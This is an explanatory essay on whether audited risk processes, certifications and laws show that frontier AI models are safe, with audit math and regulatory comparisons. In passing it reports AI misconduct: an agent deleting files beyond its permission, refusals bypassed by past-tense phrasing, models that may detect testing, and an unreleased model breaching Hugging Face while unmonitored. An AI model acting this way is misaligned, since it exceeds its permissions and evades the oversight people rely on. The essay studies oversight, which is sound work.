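# Does a conforming risk process show that a frontier AI model is safe?

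## What is a conforming process, and what is a safe model?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They write software, answer expert questions in science and medicine, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Attackers can use the same skills. Developers run programs to manage that risk, and outside auditors, certifiers and, in a few jurisdictions, regulators increasingly check those programs. A company that passes can show a certificate or an audit report, or point to its compliance with the law. People disagree about how much this should reassure the public about the model itself.

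Process conformity is the finding that an organization's procedures, documents and controls meet a standard, a law or the organization's own policy. A safety property is a fact about the model or its deployment that is relevant to harm, such as what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how often a safeguard around it fails. Whether a safety property holds doesn't depend on whether anyone has documented it.

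### How an outsider checks a management system

A process auditor usually examines a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organization runs some activity. For an AI developer, this might include a written policy on which dangers staff look for before a release, a named person who can stop the release, minutes of the meeting that reviewed the test results, and a log of incidents and how staff responded to each. The glossary of the EU's railway agency, ERA, reproduces a longer list, which includes an organization's beliefs, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the body behind most of the well-known voluntary standards.

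ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. It therefore matters which of these a given certificate covers. Commercial certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers' competence.

The check follows a fixed cycle, as summarized by the American accreditation body IAS (2021): an initial audit in two stages, a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and a recertification audit in the third. The German certifier TÜV NORD conducts both initial stages at the client's site, according to its *Description of the certification process* (2025). In stage 1, auditors typically read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff, sample records and compare what people do with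 what the documents prescribe. They record any mismatch as a "nonconformity", which the company has to deal with. Throughout, the auditor checks whether the organization does what the requirements call for. The same is true of audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Its certificates do not attest that any particular system is safe, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

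A conforming process differs from a safe model in the way that a certified kitchen differs from a safe meal. To certify a restaurant kitchen for food safety, an auditor checks that the cooks log fridge temperatures, wash their hands, keep raw chicken away from the salad and know how to trace a bad delivery. The auditor does not check whether a particular customer's chicken carries enough salmonella to make her ill. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, an association of accreditation bodies, says that certification applies to a company's food-safety management system, not to its food, and does not mean that the company will never have to recall a product.

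Data from Tennessee give a rough idea of how weakly a restaurant's inspection score can be related to the safety of its food. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) analyzed 167,574 routine inspections, each scored out of 100, and looked up 49 restaurants that had caused outbreaks of foodborne illness. Those restaurants averaged 81.2 at their last routine inspection before the outbreak, compared with 82.2 for all inspections, so a diner who knew the scores would have had no useful warning. Part of the reason is that inspectors mostly marked restaurants down for dirty floors, walls and equipment that never touches food. None of the 12 most common violations was on the state's list of critical hazards. Scores also varied widely between inspectors, whose personal averages ranged from 69 to 92.

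The sample of 49 is small and many outbreaks go unreported, so the study could have missed a modest link. Jones and colleagues also point out that expecting an inspector probably improves compliance, and a comparison among inspected restaurants cannot show a benefit they all share. Still, comparing process audits to restaurant inspections favors the audits in one respect, because a health inspector looks inside the fridge, while an auditor of a management system may look only at the temperature log.

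### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what surrounds it

It is harder to name the counterpart of salmonella for a frontier model, because a model can be unsafe in several ways. Some involve its capabilities, meaning what it can do when a user or tester elicits them. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if used or misused, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks or guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

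Others concern its dispositions, or what it tends to do when left to itself. A misaligned disposition is a tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users, or to act recklessly in pursuit of a task. For example, an AI agent might delete files it has no permission to touch because that is the quickest way to finish the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, calls these tendencies "propensities" and concludes that current methods measure neither capabilities nor propensities reliably. One experiment it describes shows that standard tests can miss a disposition. Researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores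 on standard tests stayed about the same.

A model's safety also depends on how reliable the safeguards around it are. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, add filters that scan questions and answers, monitor use, and limit who gets access. The safety property here is the rate at which these safeguards fail. A company's process can include installing a filter, documenting it and reviewing it every quarter, but the documents may not show how many requests for help with a nerve agent get past the filter once the model is deployed. Researchers have bypassed some models' refusals by putting the harmful request in the past tense.

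A model's risk depends on these properties in combination. A model that is bad at hacking can do little damage to computer networks however recklessly it behaves, and a very capable one may be tolerable if only a few vetted defenders can use it. So whether a model is safe always depends on who uses it, for what, and with which safeguards.

A model evaluation tests the model itself for a capability or behavior. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. A typical commitment is to tighten security and access if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An auditor checks the process by confirming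 that the company followed its framework, and begins to examine the model by asking whether the evaluation results support the safety case's conclusion.

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks of five large developers with international risk management standards. They found that the frameworks often do not spell out how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards are stricter on this point, but they are often abstract, and their drafters did not have frontier models in mind.

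### Learned in training, discovered afterward

For most manufactured goods, a conforming process is fairly good evidence of a conforming product because somebody specified the product. An engineer writes down how thick a brake disc must be, the factory measures the discs, and the quality system exists to keep them within tolerance. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, the companion statement from IAF and ISO for the general quality standard, relies on this link. It describes a certified company as one that specifies its product's characteristics, then monitors and controls them. Even so, it adds that certification does not ensure that every product will conform.

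Developers do not specify a frontier model in that way. They choose the data, a design and a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. Computers then adjust billions or trillions of internal numbers until the model does well on the objective. Developers want an assistant that is accurate and does no harm, but this overlaps only partly with the objective they can optimize, and the corrections they add later do not hold for every input. Researchers also often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Engineers in older safety-critical industries must often show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior.

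So developers find out what a model can do after they train it. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic's tests showed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploit them, on its own. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes on a model's tests and known risks. The company had not trained the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of partners, for defensive work, but noted that its safety framework had not required this restriction. A general release would apparently have conformed to the framework too.

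Drug makers, like developers of frontier models, learn what their product does by trying it. A clean factory can make a pure pill that damages the liver, so regulators require clinical trials as well as clean factories. But a general-purpose model does an open-ended number of things, while a drug does only one or a few.

### Three claims and a reply

Critics who say that a conforming process shows little about a model often make three claims in one breath. Each needs its own evidence.

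One claim is that conformity does not logically guarantee safety. Hardly anyone disputes this, since a conforming company could conceivably have a dangerous model, and ISO concedes that conformity does not guarantee safe food. But this claim alone is a weak criticism, because almost no evidence guarantees the conclusion it supports.

A more substantial claim is that conformity is weak evidence of safety. This is an empirical matter and one of degree. Passing an audit counts in favor of a model's safety to the extent that developers of safe models pass more often than developers of unsafe ones:

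$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})}$$

The last fraction is the audit's whole contribution. If developers of unsafe models seldom pass, the fraction is large and a certificate is good evidence of safety. If they pass nearly as often as developers of safe models, it is close to one and a certificate should barely change anyone's estimate. The Tennessee scores suggested a fraction close to one.

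The claim that conformity creates false confidence is about the people who rely on certificates. Rae and Alexander (2017) named this problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. They find that safety activities can provide unwarranted assurance, both in accident histories and in everyday safety work. The British Army's Ajax armored vehicle may be a more recent example. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) lists "decontextualised assurance" among four failings in that program. Such cases show that false assurance occurs, but not how often, because analysts tend to look for it after something has gone wrong.

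False confidence comes from trusting evidence more than it deserves, however good the evidence is. People can be overconfident about a strong certificate if they treat it as proof, and a worthless one does no harm if nobody believes it. The wording of the food-safety statement might lead people to treat a certificate as proof. It says that a certified company controls its hazards "to provide assurance to its customers that the food is safe", and notes a few pages later that nobody has certified the food.

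Defenders of process can fairly reply that a sound process is necessary for knowing whether a model is safe. Somebody has to decide which dangers to test for, run the tests before release, keep the results, and have the authority to act on bad ones. A model evaluation is itself a step in a process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims and evaluate both their systems and their practices, so that even skeptics could have "justified confidence". A sound process is not necessary for safety itself, since a careless developer may get lucky and release a safe model.

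There is also some evidence that restaurant inspection reduces harm overall. *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent...* (Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg, 2024) compared 70 local agencies in the United States. After adjustment for how the agencies handled complaints, those that gave restaurants letter grades reported 93% fewer restaurant outbreaks than those that did not. The result is shaky because agencies that used numerical scores reported about three times as many outbreaks, and because the printed confidence interval for letter grades does not contain the estimate, probably due to a misplaced decimal point. Still, it illustrates how a grading scheme could make a whole city's food safer even if a restaurant's score is a poor guide to the safety of a particular meal.

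The reply is compatible with all three claims, even in its strongest form, that no model is safe without a sound process. Suppose that is true and that every sound process passes its audit. Suppose also that there are 200 models, half of them safe. All 100 safe models then come from companies that pass. If 80 of the 100 unsafe models do too, a pass raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to 56% (100 out of 180), and a fail lowers it to zero. In this example, a sound process is necessary for safety, but a pass doesn't guarantee safety and is only weak evidence of it, so a buyer who stops worrying on seeing the certificate is making a mistake. The figure of 80 is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If only 5 of the unsafe models came from companies that pass, a pass would mean a 95% chance of safety.

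## What do certificates and legal compliance attest?

The chance that a company with an unsafe model passes an audit depends on what the auditor asks to see. The best-known certificate for AI developers is based on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The standard applies to organizations of any size that provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024).

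### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

The mandatory requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as ISO's standards for quality and information security. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits these clauses into 159 obligations that an auditor can check one at a time, with the aim of turning audit records into more useful advice.

Under clause 4, the company sets the scope of its management system, meaning the activities it covers. The auditor examines only those activities. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Under clause 6, the company sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, designs a process for assessing risks against them, and chooses measures to reduce the risks it finds. It must also consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse.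 Designated managers then approve any remaining risk.

Clause 7 covers staff competence, resources and record-keeping. Clause 8 requires the company to assess risks at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change. Clause 9 requires staff to monitor and measure how well the system works, conduct internal audits and report to top management, who must review the results. Clause 10 requires the company to correct nonconformities and look for their causes.

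The company writes the risk criteria itself, and clause 6 does not specify how strict they must be. Two developers with identical models and test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, and both conform. The standard also defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization does what it planned and gets the results it planned, so a company with modest plans can count as fully effective.

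Annex A adds 38 reference controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Their nine groups range from AI policy and data quality to relations with suppliers. Twenty-five of the controls require the company to document something, such as the computing resources a system uses or the company's plan for telling users about incidents. A few come closer to requiring an outcome. For example, the company must ensure that its training data meet its quality requirements, and that a system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment. But the company decides what the requirements are in both cases.

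A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It works out which ones it needs, checks them against the list, adds its own where the list falls short, and records the outcome in a statement of applicability. There it must justify every control it includes or leaves out, and one permitted reason for leaving a control out is that its own risk assessment did not call for it. Annex B gives more detailed advice on each control, but a company does not have to explain why it departs from that advice.

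The auditor then compares a sample of records with these documents. Sampling is better at finding bad habits than single lapses. Suppose a developer released 12 models in a year and skipped a required test for one of them. An auditor who picks three releases at random will miss the lapse 75% of the time. If the developer skipped the test for four of the 12, the auditor will miss all four only 25% of the time:

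$$P(\text{miss})=\binom{12-k}{3}\Big/\binom{12}{3}$$

Here $k$ is the number of releases without the test. The numbers are invented, but one dangerous release may matter more than a dozen harmless paperwork lapses.

Frontier models can change several times between the certifier's yearly surveillance visits. Anthropic released Claude 3.7, Claude 4 and Claude 4.5 models in the 12 months after it received its certificate. Clause 8 requires a company to reassess its risks before changes of that size, but the certifier may not review the reassessment until the next visit, when the model may have been on sale for months.

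Auditors are subject to their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, includes specific competence criteria for auditors because the market is new. These criteria should reduce the risk that someone who has only audited office security certifies an AI developer. But auditing an AI management system takes different skills from eliciting a model's hacking abilities, and an auditor with both would still be auditing against ISO/IEC 42001.

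### An example: testing for cyber capabilities

Suppose a developer tests every new model on 40 hacking exercises, each of which requires breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer. Under the developer's policy, a model that solves more than half of them needs extra safeguards before release. The latest model solves 12, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards.

To confirm that the company tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, an auditor would probably start with the risk criteria, where she should find the threshold of one half. She would then check that the latest risk assessment lists misuse of the model for cyberattacks, with an estimate of the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood. If the statement of applicability includes control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, she would ask for the document that describes the tests and the criteria for using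 them. According to the guidance in Annex B, the document might cover the testing method, how staff selected the test data, and the criteria for release.

Next she would pick a release and follow it through the records. She would expect the results of the 40 exercises with a date and model version, evidence that the testers were qualified, a deployment plan, and a manager's approval dated before the release. She might also interview one of the testers to check that his account matches the documents. If everything is in order, the company conforms.

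This check has some value because it could reveal that staff skipped the tests under deadline pressure, ran them on an earlier version of the model, or released the model without approval. Any of these failures could lead to the release of a dangerous model, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to avoid them.

However, an auditor could complete the check without asking:

- Do the 40 exercises resemble attacks on real, defended networks?
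- Did the testers give the model good tools, enough time and many attempts, or did it solve 12 because they gave up early?
- Did the model refuse some exercises that it could have solved, and would it still refuse after a user had found a way around its safeguards?
- Could the model tell that it was taking a test?
- Why is one half the right threshold?
- What can the model do that none of the exercises covers?

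A conscientious auditor has some basis for raising a few of these. Clause 6 requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and clause 9 requires the company to choose measurement methods that ensure valid results. She could ask how the company knows that its exercises measure hacking ability. The company might answer with a memo saying that the exercises come from a respected public benchmark and that two experts reviewed them. She could accept this or press further, but she has no test of her own to compare with the company's. The standard does not require her to run the model, and none of its clauses or reference controls mentions offensive cyber capabilities.

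A bad test result would not be a nonconformity. If the model had solved 30 exercises, the company would have to follow its policy and add safeguards, and the auditor would look for evidence that it did. The standard does not limit what the model may be able to do. The company could even raise its threshold to 35 exercises, as long as it planned the change, documented it and had managers accept the remaining risk. The auditor might find this suspicious but would struggle to name a requirement that the change violates.

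Surve and colleagues, who focus mainly on robots and vehicles, illustrate the gap between conformity and assurance by auditing a fictional company that runs a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Almost 90% of the audit's entries conformed to the standard, but only 34% of those reached what the researchers considered a high level of assurance. Under other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. Because the researchers created both the company and the rating scheme, these figures are not evidence of how real companies would perform. The audit does show how a procedure can satisfy a clause while nobody monitors it closely, improves it or connects it to the technical parts of the system. Even the assurance ratings cover only the company's practices, because the method does not test the vehicles.

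### Who holds a certificate, and for what

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certifications, according to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. She calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark and says it is valuable for nervous corporate customers, but adds that it does not guarantee that Claude cannot be misused or that ChatGPT will always be accurate. She writes that the large technology companies have had parts of their AI operations certified, so knowing that a company is certified is not enough to tell which parts are covered.

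A certificate's scope states what it covers. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, is a typical example. Its scope covers the company's AI-based automation products, the cloud services that host them, and the teams that build and support them. It also includes other companies' language models, which Automation Anywhere accesses through cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The certificate cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability and expires after three years. In small print, A-LIGN adds that the certificate shall "in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified.

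Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, says that its clients generally limit the scope of certification to services for customers, because customers are usually the ones who ask for the certificate. Clients can choose a wider scope. A frontier developer that chose the narrower one could leave out a model that it uses internally for months before release, even though its own staff and computers are exposed to the model during that time.

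Anthropic's certificate dates from January 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) named Schellman as the issuer and referred readers to its Trust Center for the certificate, but did not give the scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), from October, doesn't state the scope either. Anthropic lists the standard on a help page among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, and describes the credentials of its consumer products on a separate page. This suggests that the certificate mainly covers services for business customers, but it doesn't settle whether the certificate also covers training or the internal use of unreleased models.

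Anthropic's description of the certificate is mostly careful. The company calls it independent validation that it has implemented "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", which is a claim about a management system that an auditor can check. But the company's list of what the framework includes contains "Rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended", and a reader could easily conclude that Schellman had found the testing rigorous, or even found that Claude behaves as intended. The standard requires a company to define its tests and criteria and evaluate the results, but it has no measure of rigor for a frontier model. Anthropic also hopes the certificate will assure the public of its commitment to AI safety, which is a weaker claim than that its systems are safe.

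OpenAI gives the scope but not the date. On its *Security & privacy* page, which listed the standard by June 2026, the company says it maintains an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 that covers its consumer and business "products and models". It says it does so as both an AI producer and an AI provider, roughly a company that develops AI and one that supplies it to customers. This is broader than the typical scope Schellman describes. The word "certified" appears only on a badge, with no auditor or issue date beside it. The standard is also missing from OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a July table of which products fall under which audit, and from the certifications named in the introduction to its *Trust Portal*. Bologa counts OpenAI among the certified companies, and the gaps may just mean that the company updates its pages at different times. Still, these pages don't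 show what an outside auditor examined at OpenAI, or when.

Other certificates have narrower scopes. Microsoft's covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, assistants that run on models from OpenAI and other developers. It therefore concerns how Microsoft manages its assistants and is no evidence about how OpenAI trained its models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that the second yearly audit found no nonconformities and suggested no improvements. This result could mean that Microsoft manages AI very well or that the requirements are easy for a large company to meet, and an outsider cannot tell which without knowing how many companies fail.

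IBM's certificate comes closest to certifying a model, since it covers the company's Granite language models. But Schellman, which also audited IBM, examined how the company manages its AI systems, including its governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards. IBM tells developers building with Granite that the certificate provides "an additional layer of trust", and they may well take this as a statement about the models themselves.

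### What the law requires

ISO certification is voluntary, but some duties concerning AI risk are now law. The broadest of these laws, the European Union's AI Act, places separate duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on providers of general-purpose models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the Act applies to the tool and the model separately. Each company is responsible for its own product.

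For high-risk systems, European standards bodies are writing technical standards that spell out what the Act requires. They published EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat them as complying with the matching parts of the law unless evidence shows otherwise. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe this as the link between abstract legal duties and compliance a company can demonstrate. They also note that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically amount to compliance, because it covers only the management system.

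The presumption from EN 18286 covers only the Act's article on quality management, which requires a provider to have written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reporting and other matters. Other articles and standards cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues list seven main standards in preparation, and by January 2026 only the one on quality management had completed its public consultation. A provider could therefore earn the presumption for its procedures and still sell a system that breaks the law. The researchers conclude that if a high-risk agent's behavior drifts in ways its provider cannot trace, the agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, however well the provider runs its quality system.

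Products also often go on sale without an outside check, because the Act lets providers of most types of high-risk system assess their own conformity. National authorities can investigate later. For most medical devices that carry more than a low risk, by contrast, the EU requires an outside body to audit the maker's quality system. When Bologa wrote about EN 18286 after its publication in July, the Commission had not yet recognized it. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

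For frontier models, the more relevant document is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed while Meta refused. All four companies must still meet the duties in the Act, which require them to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing.

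A company that signs the chapter commits to writing a safety framework and to several things that an ISO auditor would not require. It has to evaluate each model for four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The evaluations must be state of the art, with a serious attempt to elicit the model's full capabilities. Independent outside evaluators must take part, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The company may release the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and it must explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

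So the code does require tests and, in a sense, a result. The company still defines what counts as acceptable, but it has to justify its criteria to a regulator that can disagree. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the strongest outside check in the laws discussed here, although they are only four months old. Two days before they took effect, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code. This outline is the company's own account of its compliance, and the AI Office does not have to accept it.

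California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days.

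SB 53 does not prescribe any test or limit what a released model may be able to do. If a company's framework permits the release of a model with strong hacking skills, the release complies. No one routinely audits the company either. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about its risks. These penalties give a published framework more force than a voluntary promise, but they also give the company a reason to commit to less in its framework.

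New York nearly required models themselves to meet a safety standard. In June 2025, legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amendments removed the prohibition. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. If the office hires people who can test models, it could learn more than California can from reading published documents,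 but the act does not require it to run tests.

The table compares the five on the points that matter for judging a model.

| | Documented process | Test of the model | Result the model must achieve | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required | The company defines its own | None | A certification body hired by the company, yearly, from a sample of records |
| EN 18286 (high-risk systems) | Required | Written test procedures | None in this standard; other parts of the AI Act cover accuracy and robustness | Usually the provider itself; national authorities can investigate later |
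| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Required | Required for four risks, usually with outside evaluators | Risks acceptable by the company's own justified criteria | The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself |
| SB 53 (California) | Required and published | Whatever the company's framework provides for | None | The attorney general, who can sue; no routine audit |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Required and published | Whatever the company's framework provides for | None | The attorney general and a new state office |

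## Why might a conforming process reveal little about the model?

As in the earlier example of 200 models, a certificate is informative only if developers of unsafe models are less likely to hold one. Suppose a customer thinks, before she sees any paperwork, that a model has a 70% chance of being safe. Suppose also that 95% of developers of safe models hold a certificate, and so do 90% of developers of unsafe ones. When she learns that this developer holds one, she should raise her estimate to about 71%:

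$$\frac{0.70\times0.95}{0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.90}=\frac{0.665}{0.935}\approx0.71$$

If only 30% of the developers of unsafe models held a certificate, seeing one would raise her estimate that the model is safe to about 88% (0.665 out of 0.755). A missing certificate would also be stronger evidence, lowering her estimate to 14%, compared with 54% if nearly everyone held one.

Nobody has measured these percentages for frontier AI. If every frontier developer ends up with a certificate, which doesn't seem far off, the certificate will be useless for telling safe models from unsafe ones. Certification could still have made all of them safer, but that benefit belongs in the customer's starting estimate of 70%, and she would need other evidence to know whether it exists.

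The share of unsafe models that get through depends partly on the auditor and partly on the rules. Some developers end up with an unsafe model because they broke a rule, for instance by skipping a test. Others follow every rule and still end up with one. A process auditor has some chance of catching the rule-breakers but will pass all the rule-followers. If $f$ is the share of unsafe models whose developers followed the rules, and $m$ is the chance that the auditor misses a breach, then

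$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})=f+(1-f)\,m$$

With $f$ at 80% and $m$ at 50%, this gives the 90% in the example. An auditor who never misses a breach would only lower it to 80%, and the customer's estimate would rise to 73% instead of 71%. So if $f$ is large, stricter audits against the same rules will not help much. The argument against relying on process conformity is mostly that $f$ is large for frontier models.

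### Processes that people have checked against results

In some industries $f$ is close to zero. Canners cannot test every can for the spores that cause botulism, because opening a can ruins it, so they rely on records of time and temperature. Microbiologists have heated known quantities of spores and counted the survivors, and found that about 0.2 minutes at 121°C kills nine in ten. At that rate, two and a half minutes cuts their number by a factor of roughly a trillion. If an accurate log shows that the coldest spot in the can spent three minutes at that temperature, the can is almost certainly free of live spores. An auditor can therefore learn a great deal about the food from the log alone.

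Nobody has measured whether better development processes lead to fewer dangerous frontier models. That would require many models developed under better and worse processes, and a count of how many in each group turned out to be dangerous. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the worst harms are rare or have not happened yet.

Safety-critical software is an intermediate case that engineers have argued about for decades. Developers of aircraft software generally follow a standard called DO-178C, which has stricter requirements for software whose failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, they must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, have independent staff check the work, and show that their tests exercise the program's logic thoroughly. These steps don't measure how often the software will fail. Aviation authorities want catastrophic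 failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. The authorities therefore accept evidence about how the developers worked.

A committee of the US National Academies examined this practice in its 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems*. It concluded that developers need a rigorous process to keep their evidence trustworthy, but that the process itself is not evidence that the software is dependable. It wanted developers to state explicitly which properties a system must have and then argue, from tests and analysis, that the system has them. This is close to a safety case, a method with a history in other safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

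Defenders of process standards can cite the very good safety record of airliners, though it does not show how much the software standard contributes. Airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots, and investigators who look into every crash. The committee also complained that there was too little reliable data on software failures to settle such questions. Still, an auditor of aircraft software can at least examine the product by tracing its written requirements to the code, but frontier models have no such requirements.

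### How a developer can follow the rules and still have an unsafe model

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to commissioning a third-party review roughly once a year. The review will check whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore find full compliance even though an unsafe model had passed through the process, and this could happen in at least four ways.

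**The company can rewrite the rules.** Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February, dropped that commitment. The stronger safeguards for future models became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. If Anthropic had trained a more dangerous model without the matching safeguards, an auditor could have found a breach in January and none in March, even though the model had not changed.

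The change was smaller than it looks in one respect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research group GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) point out that a footnote in the older policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They add that the company did not weaken any protections already in place. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more critical essay, treats the change as the abandonment of many previous commitments.

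The thresholds have changed since February too. In version 3.0, one threshold covered models that could significantly help a team, such as a moderately resourced one with expert support, make biological or chemical weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, it covered models that could replace the scarce specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires less damage but more ability, so a model that gives substantial help without replacing a specialist could have crossed it in February but not in July. Anthropic disclosed the change, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it. The policy requires the board to approve such changes, so a reviewer would find that the company had followed its policy when it changed the threshold.

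Abandoning a promise does not always lead to worse behavior. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on November 30, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic said it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. An auditor who looked only for a binding commitment to pause would have marked Anthropic down and missed the delay it announced in November.

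**Staff can run the required test and measure the wrong thing.** A landlord who presses the button on a smoke alarm every month, and logs it, has checked the battery and the siren but not whether the alarm detects smoke. The 40 hacking exercises in the earlier example could fail similarly if they don't resemble real attacks. Safeguards that depend on a test result have the same problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that reserves the closest monitoring for the most capable models works only if staff know which models those are.

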